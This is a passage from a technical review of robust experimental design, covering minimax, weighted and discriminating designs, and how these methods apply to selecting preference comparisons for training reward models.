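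They tested the method on three problems. In the simplest, which is Box and Draper's problem, the experimenter uses ten measurements to fit a straight line to the parabola 1 + 2x − 0.5x² between −4 and 4. The best possible line has a mean squared error of 5.7, while a line through the two ends has one of 34. Combining information with representativeness gave a lower error than either random selection or the standard Bayesian design, and adding the last number lowered it further. This further improvement can't come from errors offsetting each other on the test cases, because the error of the best line is uncorrelated with every straight line, which makes the last part of the decomposition exactly zero here.

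The other problems were locating two sound sources from loudness measurements and choosing when to take blood samples after giving a drug. The full method again had the lowest error in the main results, even though its measurements resembled the test data less than those of any other method. Low error therefore does not always require representative data.

The results depended on two settings, which control the weight on representativeness and the strictness of the last number. With some values, the full method did worse than random selection in the drug problem, the sound problem, and a version of the parabola problem with an added cubic term. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of settings to future work. When the model was correct, all the methods reached similar errors in the parabola problem, regardless of how representative their measurements were.

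### Learning more cautiously

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, instead change how the experimenter learns from each result. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Their version multiplies it by

exp(−η × loss),

where the experimenter chooses both the loss and the learning rate η. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and η is 1, this is ordinary updating. If η is 0.6, ten verdicts change the beliefs as much as six would have. Other losses give less weight to measurements far from what the model expects, which protects against outliers. The same loss also determines which measurement the method chooses next, so results that look contaminated have less influence on the design.

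One of the four experiments is close to preference learning. A simulated person chooses between two baskets of goods, and the experimenter tries to learn the person's preferences from ten choices. With η = 0.6, the method had low error when the model was correct, when some data were outliers, and when the noise distribution differed from the assumed one. The losses designed for outliers couldn't be used in this task because they require a differentiable likelihood.

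In the other problems, the benefit depended on the kind of error. In the problem of locating two objects, the cautious methods did better than standard Bayesian design when outliers contaminated the signals, but the standard design performed well when the noise distribution was only slightly wrong. In the drug problem, the outlier-resistant losses were often best when the model was wrong but did worse than the alternatives when it was correct. When the model was wrong, using the ordinary likelihood with a learning rate of 0.2 made predictions worse as data accumulated.

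Barlas and colleagues also tested Tang and colleagues' method on the drug problem with outliers or the wrong noise. Its error was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it off the plot. The same method had performed best in Tang and colleagues' own drug experiment, where the model had the wrong formula for absorption. Robustness to one kind of misspecification evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to another.

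For reward models, a lower learning rate doesn't change which weights best fit a given set of labels, because it discounts every verdict by the same factor. With many labels, the estimate still converges to the best-fitting parameter for the chosen comparisons. A lower learning rate can change which comparisons the method selects and stop early errors from influencing that selection, but in the two-group example it wouldn't move the fitted weight of 0.80 back towards 0.5.

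### Reweighting the labels

Importance weighting moves the estimate back. It gives each label a weight of 1/ω, so comparisons the method oversampled count for less and those it undersampled count for more. In the two-group example, half the labels came from a group that makes up 80% of the pool. Each of those labels gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each of the others gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The contributions to b are again −0.04 and +0.04, and the fitted weight converges to 0.5.

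Importance weighting removes only the bias that selection added. If the judge's errors don't cancel over the candidate pool, the pool's bias remains. Weighting also fits the reward model to that pool, which may differ from the comparisons the model is used for.

An active method normally never labels the same comparison twice, and this complicates the calculation because the probabilities change after every pick. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive the right weights for this case. Suppose the pool has N comparisons, the budget is M, and the method picked its m-th comparison with probability q. The label's weight is

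1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

Random selection gives every label a weight of 1. With 175 labels from a pool of 4,900, if the first comparison picked was ten times as likely to be picked as under random selection, its label gets a weight of 0.13. If it was a tenth as likely, the weight is 9.7. With these weights, the average loss on the labeled comparisons is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the population the pool was drawn from, for any model chosen independently of the labels.

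The cost is usually a higher variance. The table continues the two-group example and assumes that each label is an independent draw.

| Selection | Fitted weight converges to | Standard error with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.052 |
| Half from each group, unweighted | 0.66 | 0.045 |
| Half from each group, reweighted | 0.50 | 0.055 |
| Only 200-word differences | 0.80 | 0.042 |

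Reweighting removes the bias, but it makes the estimate less precise than under random selection, so the active design has lost its advantage. The loss of precision can be much greater. If only 2% of the labels came from the group that makes up 80% of the pool, each of those labels would have a weight of 40, and a handful of them would dominate the fit.

Higher variance isn't inevitable. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the probability of picking each case is proportional to the model's loss on it, the weighted estimate of the average loss is exact for any number of labels. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the losses in advance, but a method that tends to pick cases with high losses gets some of the benefit. An optimal design for comparisons selects for informative features instead, so there is no particular reason to expect it to approximate sampling by loss.

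When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, reweighting clearly helped, giving nearly the same line as fitting to the whole pool. It didn't help neural networks that classified images, and in several cases made them slightly worse, although it removed the bias in the estimated loss. They attribute this to overfitting. A network's loss on its training data is lower than its loss on new data because it has adapted to the training data, while actively chosen cases are harder than average and push the estimate up. These two errors partly cancel, so correcting only the second can make the network worse.

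A later result counts against this explanation. In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2022) used a kind of network that overfits little, so reweighting should have helped if this explanation were right. It didn't, and they propose one based on bias and variance instead.

Reweighting may or may not help a reward model. With a fixed embedding, the model is linear, like Farquhar and colleagues' regression. But with 4,096 weights and a few hundred labels, it can probably fit every label, and reweighting labels it already fits makes little difference. Reweighting therefore seems most useful after developers have cut the number of features well below the number of labels. Farquhar and colleagues also recommend it for evaluating a finished model on actively chosen test cases, where overfitting is no longer an issue.

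Weighting cannot correct for comparisons that the method would never select. In the last row of the table, the 100-word differences have no labels to weight. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimated average loss is then too low by the total loss on the ignored cases, divided by the size of the pool. This problem affects any method that always takes the highest-scoring comparisons. If such a method picks 175 pairs from 4,900, the other 4,725 have no chance of selection, and the labels contain no direct evidence of how wrong the model is about them.

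They suggest either turning the scores into selection probabilities, or picking at random with some small probability and otherwise following the active method. Either change gives every comparison a chance of being chosen, and a fixed share of random picks also limits how large the weights can become.

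## How does one design for the worst plausible error in the model?

A developer who doesn't know how a preference model is wrong may still be able to estimate roughly how large its error is. That estimate is enough to look for a minimax design, which has the smallest worst-case error over a set of possible truths. Huber solved the straight-line case, and Wiens later extended the method to several variables and to finite lists of measurement points, such as a candidate pool.

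### Variance, bias and ν

Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, applies Huber's approach to N possible measurement points. The departure ψ(x) is again the gap between the truth and the best version of the model, here with equal weight on each point. This makes ψ uncorrelated with every feature over the N points, because any part of ψ that the features could reproduce already belongs to the model. Otherwise ψ can have any shape, as long as

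Σ ψ(x)² ≤ τ²/n,

where n is the number of measurements and τ is a constant that the experimenter chooses.

The error of a design is the mean squared error of its predictions, summed over the N points. If the noise has variance σ², the worst case is (σ² + τ²)/n times

(1 − ν) × VAR + ν × MAXBIAS, with ν = τ²/(σ² + τ²).

VAR is the sum of the scaled variances of the N predictions. MAXBIAS is the largest possible total squared bias, divided by the total squared departure. MAXBIAS is never below 1, because even the best version of the model differs from the truth by ψ. The constant ν, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the experimenter gives to error in the model relative to noise.

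At ν = 0 only VAR matters, so the solution is the design with the lowest average prediction variance. For a straight line this is the D-optimal design, with half the measurements at each end. For other models the lowest-variance and D-optimal designs can differ, but *Large Datasets, Bias and Model Oriented Optimal Design of Experiments* (Pesce and Riccomagno, 2018) describes a determinant-based version of Wiens's loss that gives the D-optimal design at ν = 0.

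At ν = 1 only MAXBIAS matters, and the optimal design measures every point equally often. The bias in a least-squares fit depends on the average, over the measurements, of ψ(x) times each feature. With equal shares, this is the average over all N points, which is zero by the definition of ψ. The only remaining error is ψ itself, so MAXBIAS equals 1, its lowest possible value.

The right ν depends on the number of measurements, n. The formula shrinks the permitted departure as n grows, which keeps bias and variance comparable, but a real departure stays the same size. For 40 equally spaced points on the earlier parabola, with curvature 0.1 and noise of variance 1, the total squared departure is 0.039, which corresponds to a ν of 0.66 for 50 measurements, 0.85 for 150 and 0.98 for 1,500. The experimenter should therefore spread the measurements more evenly when the budget is larger.

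### Forty points on a line

Wiens's main example uses 40 equally spaced points from −1 to 1 and a straight-line model. Measuring only at the two ends gives a VAR of 54 and a MAXBIAS of 20, while measuring all 40 points equally gives a VAR of 80 and a MAXBIAS of 1.

The figure of 20 comes from a departure that raises the truth by some amount a at both ends and lowers it very slightly at the other 38 points. The line fitted to the two ends is then too high by about a everywhere. The total squared departure is about 2a², from the two raised points, and the total squared error of the line is about 40a², or 20 times as much.

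The best designs for other values of ν lie between these extremes. Wiens shows the one for ν = 0.28, and his formulas also give the other rows of this table:

| ν | Points measured | VAR | MAXBIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the two ends | 54.0 | 20 |
| 0.28 | 10, five at each end | 55.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 14, seven at each end | 56.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.83 | all but the middle eight | 61.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | all 40 equally | 80.0 | 1 |

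At ν = 0.28, the four outermost points on each side get about 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the measurements, and the fifth gets almost none. Compared with measuring only at the ends, this raises the variance by 3% and cuts the worst squared bias by 70%. The first step away from the ends adds little variance because points near the ends determine the slope almost as well. The last step, lowering MAXBIAS from 2 to 1, raises the variance by 31%.

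There isn't always a trade-off. For a line forced through zero, with possible measurements at −1, 0 and 1, Wiens finds that MAXBIAS is 1 for every symmetric design, so measuring only at −1 and 1 is best for every ν.

### Choosing ν

Few experimenters know τ, but they can instead choose ν by setting a limit on MAXBIAS and looking for the design with the lowest variance within that limit. Wiens proves that the minimax designs solve this problem. If some design had no more bias than the minimax design for a given ν but less variance, its combined loss would be lower, which contradicts the definition of the minimax design. The same argument works for a limit on the variance.

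In the 40-point example, a limit of 2 on MAXBIAS gives ν = 0.83. Accepting about 5% more variance than the minimum gives ν = 0.5. Wiens also suggests looking at √(MAXBIAS/VAR), which is 0.61 for the two ends and 0.11 for equal shares. He aimed for about a third, which led him to 0.28.

The designer still has to judge how wrong the model could be. MAXBIAS is a multiple of the squared departure, so a limit of 2 restricts how much the design may amplify an error but not how large that error is. A value of ν chosen for one pool also can't be reused for another of a different size. The limit τ²/n applies to the total over all the points, so the same ν allows a smaller average departure in a larger pool.

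### Spreading measurements into clusters

Minimax designs can be hard to compute, especially on a continuous range. In his 2015 review, Wiens describes a rule that takes less computation and approximates them in many problems. The experimenter starts from the classical optimal design and spreads the repeated measurements at each of its points over a cluster of nearby points.

*Jittering and Clustering* turns this into a recipe for polynomials. It divides the interval into pieces, one around each optimal point, and draws measurements at random from part of each piece, most often near the optimal point. For a straight line and ν = 0.5, half the measurements fall between 0.5 and 1 and the other half between −1 and −0.5, with more of them towards the ends. *Jittering and Clustering* compares designs like this with much tighter clusters, which almost coincide with the classical designs:

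| Fitted curve | Variance, tight clusters | Variance, wide clusters | Worst squared bias, tight | Worst squared bias, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.67 | 2.94 | 319 | 2.67 |
| Parabola | 4.27 | 4.65 | 213 | 2.62 |
| Cubic | 6.02 | 6.49 | 193 | 2.54 |

Wide clusters raise the variance by 8 to 10% and reduce the worst squared bias by a factor of at least 75. For the straight line, their combined worst-case loss is 2.80, about 21% above the exact minimax design's 2.31. The extra loss is reasonable for a design that takes a few lines of code.

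The large reductions in bias occur under the worst departure from the model, which is concentrated in the small region where the tight clusters lie. The benefit is smaller but still useful for a smooth curve. For the parabola with curvature 0.1 and 1,500 measurements, the integrated error is 0.0066 with the wide clusters, 0.0124 with the two ends and 0.0044 with an even spread.

### Why a random choice helps

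Waite and Woods (2022), in *Minimax Efficient Random Experimental Design Strategies*, treat design as a game between a statistician and Nature, who chooses the true model that is worst for the statistician. In many such games, a player who randomises does better in the worst case than one whose move the opponent can predict.

Suppose a developer wants the average of some quantity over 1,000 comparisons but can measure only ten of them, without noise. The model assumes that the quantity is the same for every comparison, and the true values depart from this by a total squared amount D. If the ten comparisons are chosen in a predictable way, then in the worst case nearly all the departure falls on them, in the same direction, and the squared error of the average is about D/10. If the developer instead draws the ten at random, independently of where the departure lies, the expected squared error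 is about D/10,000 however the departure is distributed, which is about a thousand times smaller.

This protection applies to the average over possible draws, so an individual draw can still be unlucky. The error could also do as much damage as before if it were chosen after the draw. Such a choice is rarely a concern with a preference model, because the model's errors exist before anyone selects comparisons and don't react to the selection. A hostile judge who sees the batch is an exception.

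On a continuous range, fixed designs have an unlimited worst-case loss, but Waite and Woods give random designs with a finite limit on the expected loss. In *Jittering and Clustering*, drawing one point from each of ten small intervals gave lower and less variable losses than drawing all ten points independently from the same intervals.

### Random designs with weights

Azriel (2021), in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*, argues that the case for an even spread depends on fitting without weights. If the experimenter draws points from any known density that is positive everywhere and applies importance weights, the fit converges to the best line over the whole interval as the sample grows. Because the bias vanishes, the experimenter can choose the density to reduce variance.

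The variance now comes from both the noise and the departure, because each random sample catches different parts of the departure. Let h(x) be the scaled variance of the prediction at x under an even spread, which is 1 + 3x² for a line from −1 to 1. Azriel shows that the noise part is smallest when the density is proportional to √h, and the worst-case departure part is smallest when it is proportional to h. If the noise variance is at most as large as the permitted mean squared departure, the minimax density for a line is proportional to h. The ends are then four times as likely to be sampled as the middle, compared with twice as likely when noise dominates.

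In simulations with 50 measurements, and with noise variance and mean squared departure both equal to 1, the minimax density gave 14% less error than the even spread for a line fitted to a parabola, and 27% less for a parabola fitted to a cubic. Sampling in proportion to √h came within a few percent of the minimax density in both cases. These gains are worthwhile but modest, and the results suggest that the exact density isn't critical once the fit uses weights.

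*Minimax robust active learning for approximately specified regression models* (Nie, Wiens and Zhai, 2018) had already studied the same problem for choosing cases from an existing unlabelled dataset, and Azriel notes that its solution has the same form. In a candidate pool, h(x) would be a comparison's scaled variance under random selection, and its average over the pool is always d, the number of features. If h is close to d for most comparisons, sampling in proportion to h is almost the same as random selection. A developer can check whether this holds before paying for any labels.

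### A Bayesian version of the game

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) sets up a similar game for an experimenter who starts with a probability distribution over the parameters. The experimenter chooses a policy (a probability for each possible design) to maximize the information the experiment yields. Nature sees the policy but not the design drawn from it, then chooses the true distribution of parameters and outcomes to minimize that information, subject to a limit on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the experimenter's model.

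The solution changes both the analysis and the design. The experimenter should update as cautiously as in Barlas and colleagues' method, with a learning rate η between 0 and 1, but here the rule follows from the game instead of being an assumption. The design should maximise a quantity called Sibson's mutual information. When η is close to 1, this is approximately

expected information − ½(1 − η) × variance of the information.

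The experimenter therefore avoids designs whose average information is high only because of a few lucky outcomes. A lower η lets Nature depart further from the model, and as η approaches 0, no design has any guaranteed value.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested this on two simple problems. In the first, they fitted a straight line to data whose noise had more extreme values than the model assumed. The typical error with the best design fell by only 4%, from 0.257 at η = 1 to 0.247 at η = 0.056. Random designs had errors of 0.682 and 0.462, so choosing a good design mattered much more than making it robust.

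The second problem was to estimate two success rates by dividing 100 people between two groups, when the results varied more than the model allowed. The error fell by about a third, from 0.106 at η = 1 to 0.071 at η = 0.115. But the robust designs for low η were strange. At η = 0.147, the method put all 100 people in one group and relied on the prior for the other. This worked because the simulation drew the true rates from that same prior, so a developer with a poor prior couldn't count on it.

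Abdulsamad and colleagues call η a subjective choice and acknowledge that worst-case designs may be too conservative. Like Barlas and colleagues' method, the cautious updating does not change which parameter best fits a given set of comparisons.

### From a line to a pool of comparisons

Wiens's target gives each point equal weight. A developer would instead weight each comparison by how often similar ones will occur in use, which turns equal shares into random selection from a pool that matches use. Random selection is therefore the minimax design for someone who worries only about error in the model. The logistic link doesn't change this, because maximum likelihood under random selection also converges to the pool's best-fitting parameter.

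The designs for intermediate ν carry over less directly to yes-or-no verdicts, because their VAR and MAXBIAS come from least squares, while the variance of such verdicts depends on the unknown θ. Wiens mentions work by Adewale and Wiens on logistic models, which allows for errors in the log-odds formula and finds designs by numerical search. The developer must also choose a scale for the departure. A departure of 0.1 in the log-odds changes a 50% probability by 2.5 percentage points, but a 99% probability by only 0.1 points.

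Another difficulty is that developers usually label only a small part of the pool, and each comparison at most once. With 175 labels and 4,900 candidates, no fixed selection can give every comparison an equal share of the labels. In the simplest model, where all comparisons have the same features, MAXBIAS is 4,900/175 = 28 for any fixed set of 175. Random selection avoids this only because the worst-case error has to be chosen before the draw.

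If each comparison can be labelled only once, an optimal design that would label one comparison 20 times can label a cluster of 20 similar ones instead. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, the nearest neighbours may not be very similar. They may also share the same error. If the model undervalues long answers, 20 different comparisons of a long answer with a short one all contain that error, so averaging over them doesn't remove it.

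The calculation is large but feasible. Wiens's algorithm starts by decomposing the whole table of features, then adds one comparison at a time, always picking the one that lowers the loss most. Pesce and Riccomagno note that it must keep large matrices in memory, and conclude that such methods suit data with many rows and few features. For 160,800 pairs with 4,096 features, the table has 659 million entries, or about 5 gigabytes, which current hardware can handle. The number of labels is the tighter constraint. VAR is infinite when there are fewer labels than features, so a developer with a few hundred labels would first have to reduce the features to perhaps 50, and whatever the discarded features explained would then become part of ψ.

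The theory above assumes independent noise, but judges' errors may be correlated. *A Note on Minimax Robustness of Designs Against Correlated or Heteroscedastic Responses* (Wiens, 2024) proves that the same designs remain minimax over all noise patterns whose covariance matrix stays below a given size, because independent noise with equal variance is the worst of these patterns. However, this guarantee can be very weak. If every pair among 1,000 labels has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because one judge with firm habits gave them all, the limit on the covariance has to be about 101 times as high as for independent labels, and the variance part of the worst-case error grows by the same factor.

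### Mixing an optimal design with random selection

A simpler compromise than the exact minimax design is to choose most comparisons by optimal design and the rest at random. Let ξ be the D-optimal design, u the shares under random selection, and α the part of the budget that goes to random selection. The mixture is

(1 − α)ξ + αu,

and its information matrix is (1 − α)M(ξ) + αM(u). The second part can't reduce the determinant, so the determinant is at least that of (1 − α)M(ξ), which is (1 − α)ᵈ times the determinant of M(ξ). Taking the d-th root shows that the D-efficiency is at least 1 − α.

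The mixture also gives every comparison at least α times its share under random selection, so no importance weight can exceed 1/α.

With α = 0.2, the mixture loses at most 20% of the D-efficiency, and no weight exceeds 5. Collecting up to 25% more labels would make up for the lost efficiency. The largest scaled variance is at most 1.25d, so the ε√d limit on the bias from a uniformly small model error rises by at most 12%. The actual loss of efficiency is usually less than 20% because the labels collected at random also carry information. For a straight line fitted from −1 to 1, moving a fifth of the measurements from the ends to an even spread leaves a D-efficiency of 93%.

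The limit on the weights also holds when no comparison is repeated. If the developer picks comparisons one at a time, and each pick is random with probability α, every remaining comparison has at least α times its chance under random selection. Farquhar and colleagues' formula then gives a weight of at most 1/α. The efficiency guarantee becomes approximate here and requires many more labels than features.

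The two guarantees apply to different fits. D-efficiency describes the precision of an ordinary, unweighted fit when the model is correct, while weights are necessary to recover the pool's best-fitting parameter when it is wrong. The earlier example with the biased LLM judge shows how much this matters. The correct weight on length is 0.50, and the D-optimal design labels only the 20% of comparisons that differ by 200 words. With α = 0.2, the results are:

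| Selection and fit | Fitted weight converges to | Standard error with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.50 | 0.052 |
| D-optimal | 0.80 | 0.042 |
| Mixture, unweighted | 0.76 | 0.043 |
| Mixture, weighted | 0.50 | 0.092 |
| Mixture, using only the 200 random labels | 0.50 | 0.115 |

Without weights, the mixture removes very little of the bias, because random labels make up only a fifth of the total. Weighting removes all the bias that selection added, but gives a standard error 1.8 times that of random selection. In general, the weighted fit has at most 1/α times the variance of random selection with the same budget, so it is never less precise than fitting only the random labels. This guarantee is weak, and in this example a developer who intended to use the weights would have done better to select every label at random.

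The example is a hard case, because the D-optimal design ignores 80% of the pool. If the optimal design covers most of the pool, the weights stay closer to 1 and weighting loses less precision. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for estimating a presidential candidate's approval rate from a Pew survey. Its 90% confidence intervals reached their target coverage under uniform, active and robust active sampling. But this problem is simpler, because an approval rate is one average and a reward model has many parameters to estimate at once.

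The mixture is guaranteed to keep at least 80% of ξ's efficiency, but that efficiency may be below the best design's if the developer calculated ξ from a poor guess at θ. With a budget of 175 comparisons, only 35 are random, and any single draw of 35 is too small to represent a varied pool well.

The pool must also cover the comparisons that the reward model will be used for as training changes the language model's answers. Statisticians face the same problem when they measure at one range of doses and predict at another. In his 2015 review, Wiens quotes Lawless's warning that in extrapolation, even slight errors in the model quickly cancel the advantage of minimum-variance designs. Fang and Wiens found minimax designs for this situation, including one that assigns 235 animals to carcinogen doses from 1 to 500 to predict the effect at a dose of 0.5. Their method requires the experimenter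 to assume a separate limit on the model's error at the unmeasured dose, because the measurements contain no direct evidence about it. Developers can get such evidence by generating new answers during training and adding comparisons of those answers to the pool.

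## How can a design serve several models and reveal that all of them are wrong?

A minimax design guards against every departure up to a chosen size, including many that nobody expects. A researcher with a more specific worry, such as curvature or a preference for long answers, can write it down as a rival model and choose measurements that serve both models. Some designs can also show that the preferred model doesn't fit.

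### Why a check needs extra points

In the straight-line example, measurements at the two ends couldn't reveal a curve between them. Counting degrees of freedom shows how general this problem is. Suppose the experimenter takes n measurements at k distinct points and fits p parameters. The n degrees of freedom then divide into

n = p + (k − p) + (n − k).

With n observations at k distinct points, there are n degrees of freedom, and fitting a model with p parameters uses p of them. Repeated observations at the same point supply n − k, which measure noise. The remaining k − p measure how far the average at each point lies from the fitted curve. A lack-of-fit test checks whether these distances are larger than noise would explain. If k equals p, the curve passes through every average, so no degrees of freedom are left for the test.

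Many optimal designs leave no way to test whether the model fits. Dette and Franke (2001), in *Robust Designs for Polynomial Regression*, note that the classical criteria put all measurements for a polynomial of degree m at m + 1 points. An example design in *Comparing robustness properties of optimal designs under standard and compound criteria* (2017) has four measurements at each of four points. This leaves 12 degrees of freedom for estimating noise, but none for testing lack of fit if the model has four parameters.

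The position of the extra points matters too. As Wiens explains, the power of the test rises with nB/σ², where B is the mean squared gap that remains at the measured points after the closest possible fit. To meet Box and Draper's second requirement, that a design should make a wrong model visible, the experimenter needs a large B. When someone fits a straight line to a curve with curvature φ₂, a symmetric design has

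B = φ₂² × (variance of x² over the measurements).

This variance is 0 when all the measurements are at the two ends and 4/45 when they are spread evenly. It is largest, at 1/4, when half are in the middle and a quarter are at each end.

### Paying for a check in D-efficiency

In 1971 Stigler proposed keeping the D-criterion while reserving some precision for the next term of the polynomial. For a line, the design

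maximises det M₁(ξ) subject to B(ξ) ≥ ρ × (largest possible B),

where M₁ is the information matrix of the line and the experimenter chooses ρ between 0 and 1. Studden later solved the problem for polynomials in general. His solution for a line gives the middle a share of (1 − √(1 − ρ))/2 and divides the rest equally between the ends.

Läuter (1974) instead gave each model on a list a weight w and maximised the average log-determinant,

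Σₗ wₗ log det Mₗ(ξ).

Cook and Nachtsheim (1982) minimised average inefficiency. If Vₗ(ξ) is the average prediction variance under model l and Vₗ* is the lowest that any design can achieve, their criterion is

Σₗ wₗ Vₗ(ξ)/Vₗ*.

The table applies some of these ideas to a line and a parabola. The last column gives the precision of the estimated curvature as a share of the best attainable precision.

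| Design on −1 to 1 | Share in the middle | D-efficiency, line | D-efficiency, parabola | Precision for curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal for the line | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stigler, ρ = 0.5 | 15% | 92% | 90% | 50% |
| Läuter, equal weights | 25% | 87% | 98% | 75% |
| D-optimal for the parabola | 33% | 82% | 100% | 89% |
| Best for detecting curvature | 50% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Even spread | – | 58% | 58% | 36% |

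Läuter's design loses 13% of the D-efficiency for the line and is nearly optimal for the parabola. Dette and Franke choose the design that maximises the smallest of several efficiencies. When estimating the line, testing its slope and testing for curvature count equally, their design also has a quarter of the measurements in the middle.

The even spread looks poor here because the table assumes that the truth is at most a parabola, and that the researcher will fit one if the test finds curvature. A researcher who keeps the straight line whatever the test finds still gets much of the bias. The test can also miss a harmful curve. With curvature of 0.1 and noise of variance 1, Läuter's design needs about 4,200 measurements for an 80% chance of detecting the curve at the 5% level. The even spread becomes better than the two ends with far fewer measurements than that.

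### Terms that might matter

Listing every combination of possible terms quickly produces too many models. DuMouchel and Jones (1994) put all the terms into one model and divided them into primary terms, which the researcher is sure to fit, and potential terms, which are probably small. Each potential coefficient gets a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, in units of the noise. The design maximises

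det(XᵀX + K/τ²),

where X has one row per measurement and K is a diagonal matrix with 0 for each primary term and 1 for each potential one. This determinant equals the determinant of the information about the primary terms times det(L + I/τ²), where L is the information about the potential terms after fitting the primary ones. A small τ makes I/τ² large, so a bit more information in L hardly changes the product. A very large τ gives the ordinary D-optimal design for the full model.

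When a line has a potential x² term and τ = 0.2, for example, the best design with up to 25 measurements uses only the two ends. With 100 measurements, it puts 23% of them in the middle and has a D-efficiency of 88% for the line. The share in the middle approaches a third as the budget grows.

Agboto, Li and Nachtsheim (2011), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches for Constructing Robust Experimental Designs*, compared this method with an explicit list of models. They considered experiments in which each factor has a high and a low setting, and some pairs of factors may interact. Their main measure was estimation capacity, the share of the L listed models whose parameters the design can estimate:

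(1/L) Σₗ eₗ, where eₗ is 1 if the design can estimate model l and 0 otherwise.

Li and Nachtsheim's criterion from 2000 maximises this capacity first, then picks the most informative of the remaining designs.

| Measurements | Factors | Interactions in each model | Capacity, DuMouchel–Jones | Capacity, Li–Nachtsheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 9% | 82% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
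| 12 | 8 | 2 | 89% | 97% |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 89% | 100% |

The 40% arises because a standard design for five factors in eight measurements sets factor D to the product of A and B. The effect of D and the interaction of A with B then always change together, so no analysis can separate them. This design scores 18.14 on DuMouchel and Jones's criterion, as well as their own optimum. The Li–Nachtsheim design avoids such overlaps and scores almost as well, at 18.13.

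However, a design based on the explicit list takes 100 to 1,000 times as long to compute. Agboto and colleagues recommend the list when computing time is no obstacle or when a capacity near 100% is essential. For reward models, the length of the list is the obstacle. Even after an embedding is reduced to 50 features, there are 1,225 possible two-feature interactions and about 750,000 models that contain two of these interactions. DuMouchel and Jones's method needs only one matrix with 1,275 columns.

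### Designs that tell two models apart

Atkinson and Fedorov (1975) made discrimination between models the whole aim. Their T-optimal design assumes that one model η is true, gives its rival η₂ the best possible fit, and maximises the remaining gap:

Δ(ξ) = min over θ₂ of Σᵢ ξᵢ (η(xᵢ) − η₂(xᵢ, θ₂))².

Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, consider an example where the truth is 1 + x + x³ and the rival model is a straight line. The line with the smallest maximum error is 1 + 1.75x. The error, truth minus line, is x³ − 0.75x, and its absolute value peaks at 1/4 when x is −1, −1/2, 1/2 or 1. A T-optimal design takes measurements only at those points. One such design puts a sixth of the measurements at each end and a third at each inner point. Its Δ is 0.063, compared with 0.023 for an even spread, so it needs 37% as many measurements for the same power. Its D-efficiency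 for the line is 71%.

Other T-optimal designs for this problem use only three points, which is enough to show that the line is wrong but too few to estimate the four parameters of the cubic that should replace it. Dette and Titoff show that this happens in many cases. The design can also depend on a guess at the true model's parameters, and *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) warns that a wrong guess can matter a great deal.

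For yes-or-no verdicts, the squared gap becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the quantity to maximise is

min over θ of Σᵢ ξᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ σ(xᵢᵀθ)).

The best-fitting parameter minimises this same sum, so a discriminating design uses comparisons on which even that parameter predicts badly. To compute the design, the researcher has to state the probabilities pᵢ under a rival model.

### Checking in stages

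A researcher who can collect labels in stages can look for model errors in the first stage and use the results to design the next. Ruggoo and Vandebroek (2003), in *Two-stage designs robust to model uncertainty*, spend half the budget on a design that puts heavy weight on detecting potential terms. They then calculate each listed model's probability given the data and use these probabilities to choose a design for the second half that is meant to keep bias low.

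The simulations covered three problems, each with three factors and 20 to 24 measurements. In the table, the lowest possible bias score is 1, and D-efficiency refers to the primary terms.

| Problem | Bias, D-optimal | D-efficiency and bias, DuMouchel–Jones | D-efficiency and bias, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.43 | 88%, 1.28 | 74%, 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 77%, 1.27 | 62%, 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 90%, 1.14 | 77%, 1.01 |

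The two-stage design removes nearly all the avoidable bias but loses 23 to 38% of the D-efficiency. The test was favourable because the true model was always among the candidate models and the noise was small compared with the effects. *MOODE* (Koutra, Egorova and Gilmour, 2024) provides software that lets experimenters weigh precision, lack of fit and bias in this way.

### Closing the triangle

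The same counting applies to preference data. If each of K answers has its own score, the model has K − 1 free score gaps, so comparing E different pairs leaves E − (K − 1) degrees of freedom for lack of fit, as in Singh and Davidov's tests. With three answers, comparing two pairs leaves none and comparing all three leaves one. Han and colleagues' experiment had 175 labels for 175 prompts, an average of one label per prompt, and one label can't reveal a cycle.

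When the model uses shared weights on d features, k distinct comparisons leave at most k − d degrees of freedom for testing it, if the features don't overlap. With 175 comparisons and 4,096 features, the model can usually fit any set of verdicts, so none would be evidence against it. Cutting the features to 50 leaves 125 degrees of freedom. Even then, one verdict per comparison gives an observed win rate of either 0 or 100%, which is mostly noise. To test the model, the researcher needs repeated verdicts, groups of similar comparisons, or a specific extra term to test.

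Repeats are expensive. To tell a win rate of 60% from an even split, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, the number of independent verdicts must be about

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.1² = 194.

| True win rate | Labels needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

Detecting a cycle of three answers in which each beats the next 60% of the time takes about 200 labels, or 66 per pair, because one test can combine the three pairs' departures from 50%. With 1,000 labels, one could therefore check five such triples, but eight answers to one prompt form 56.

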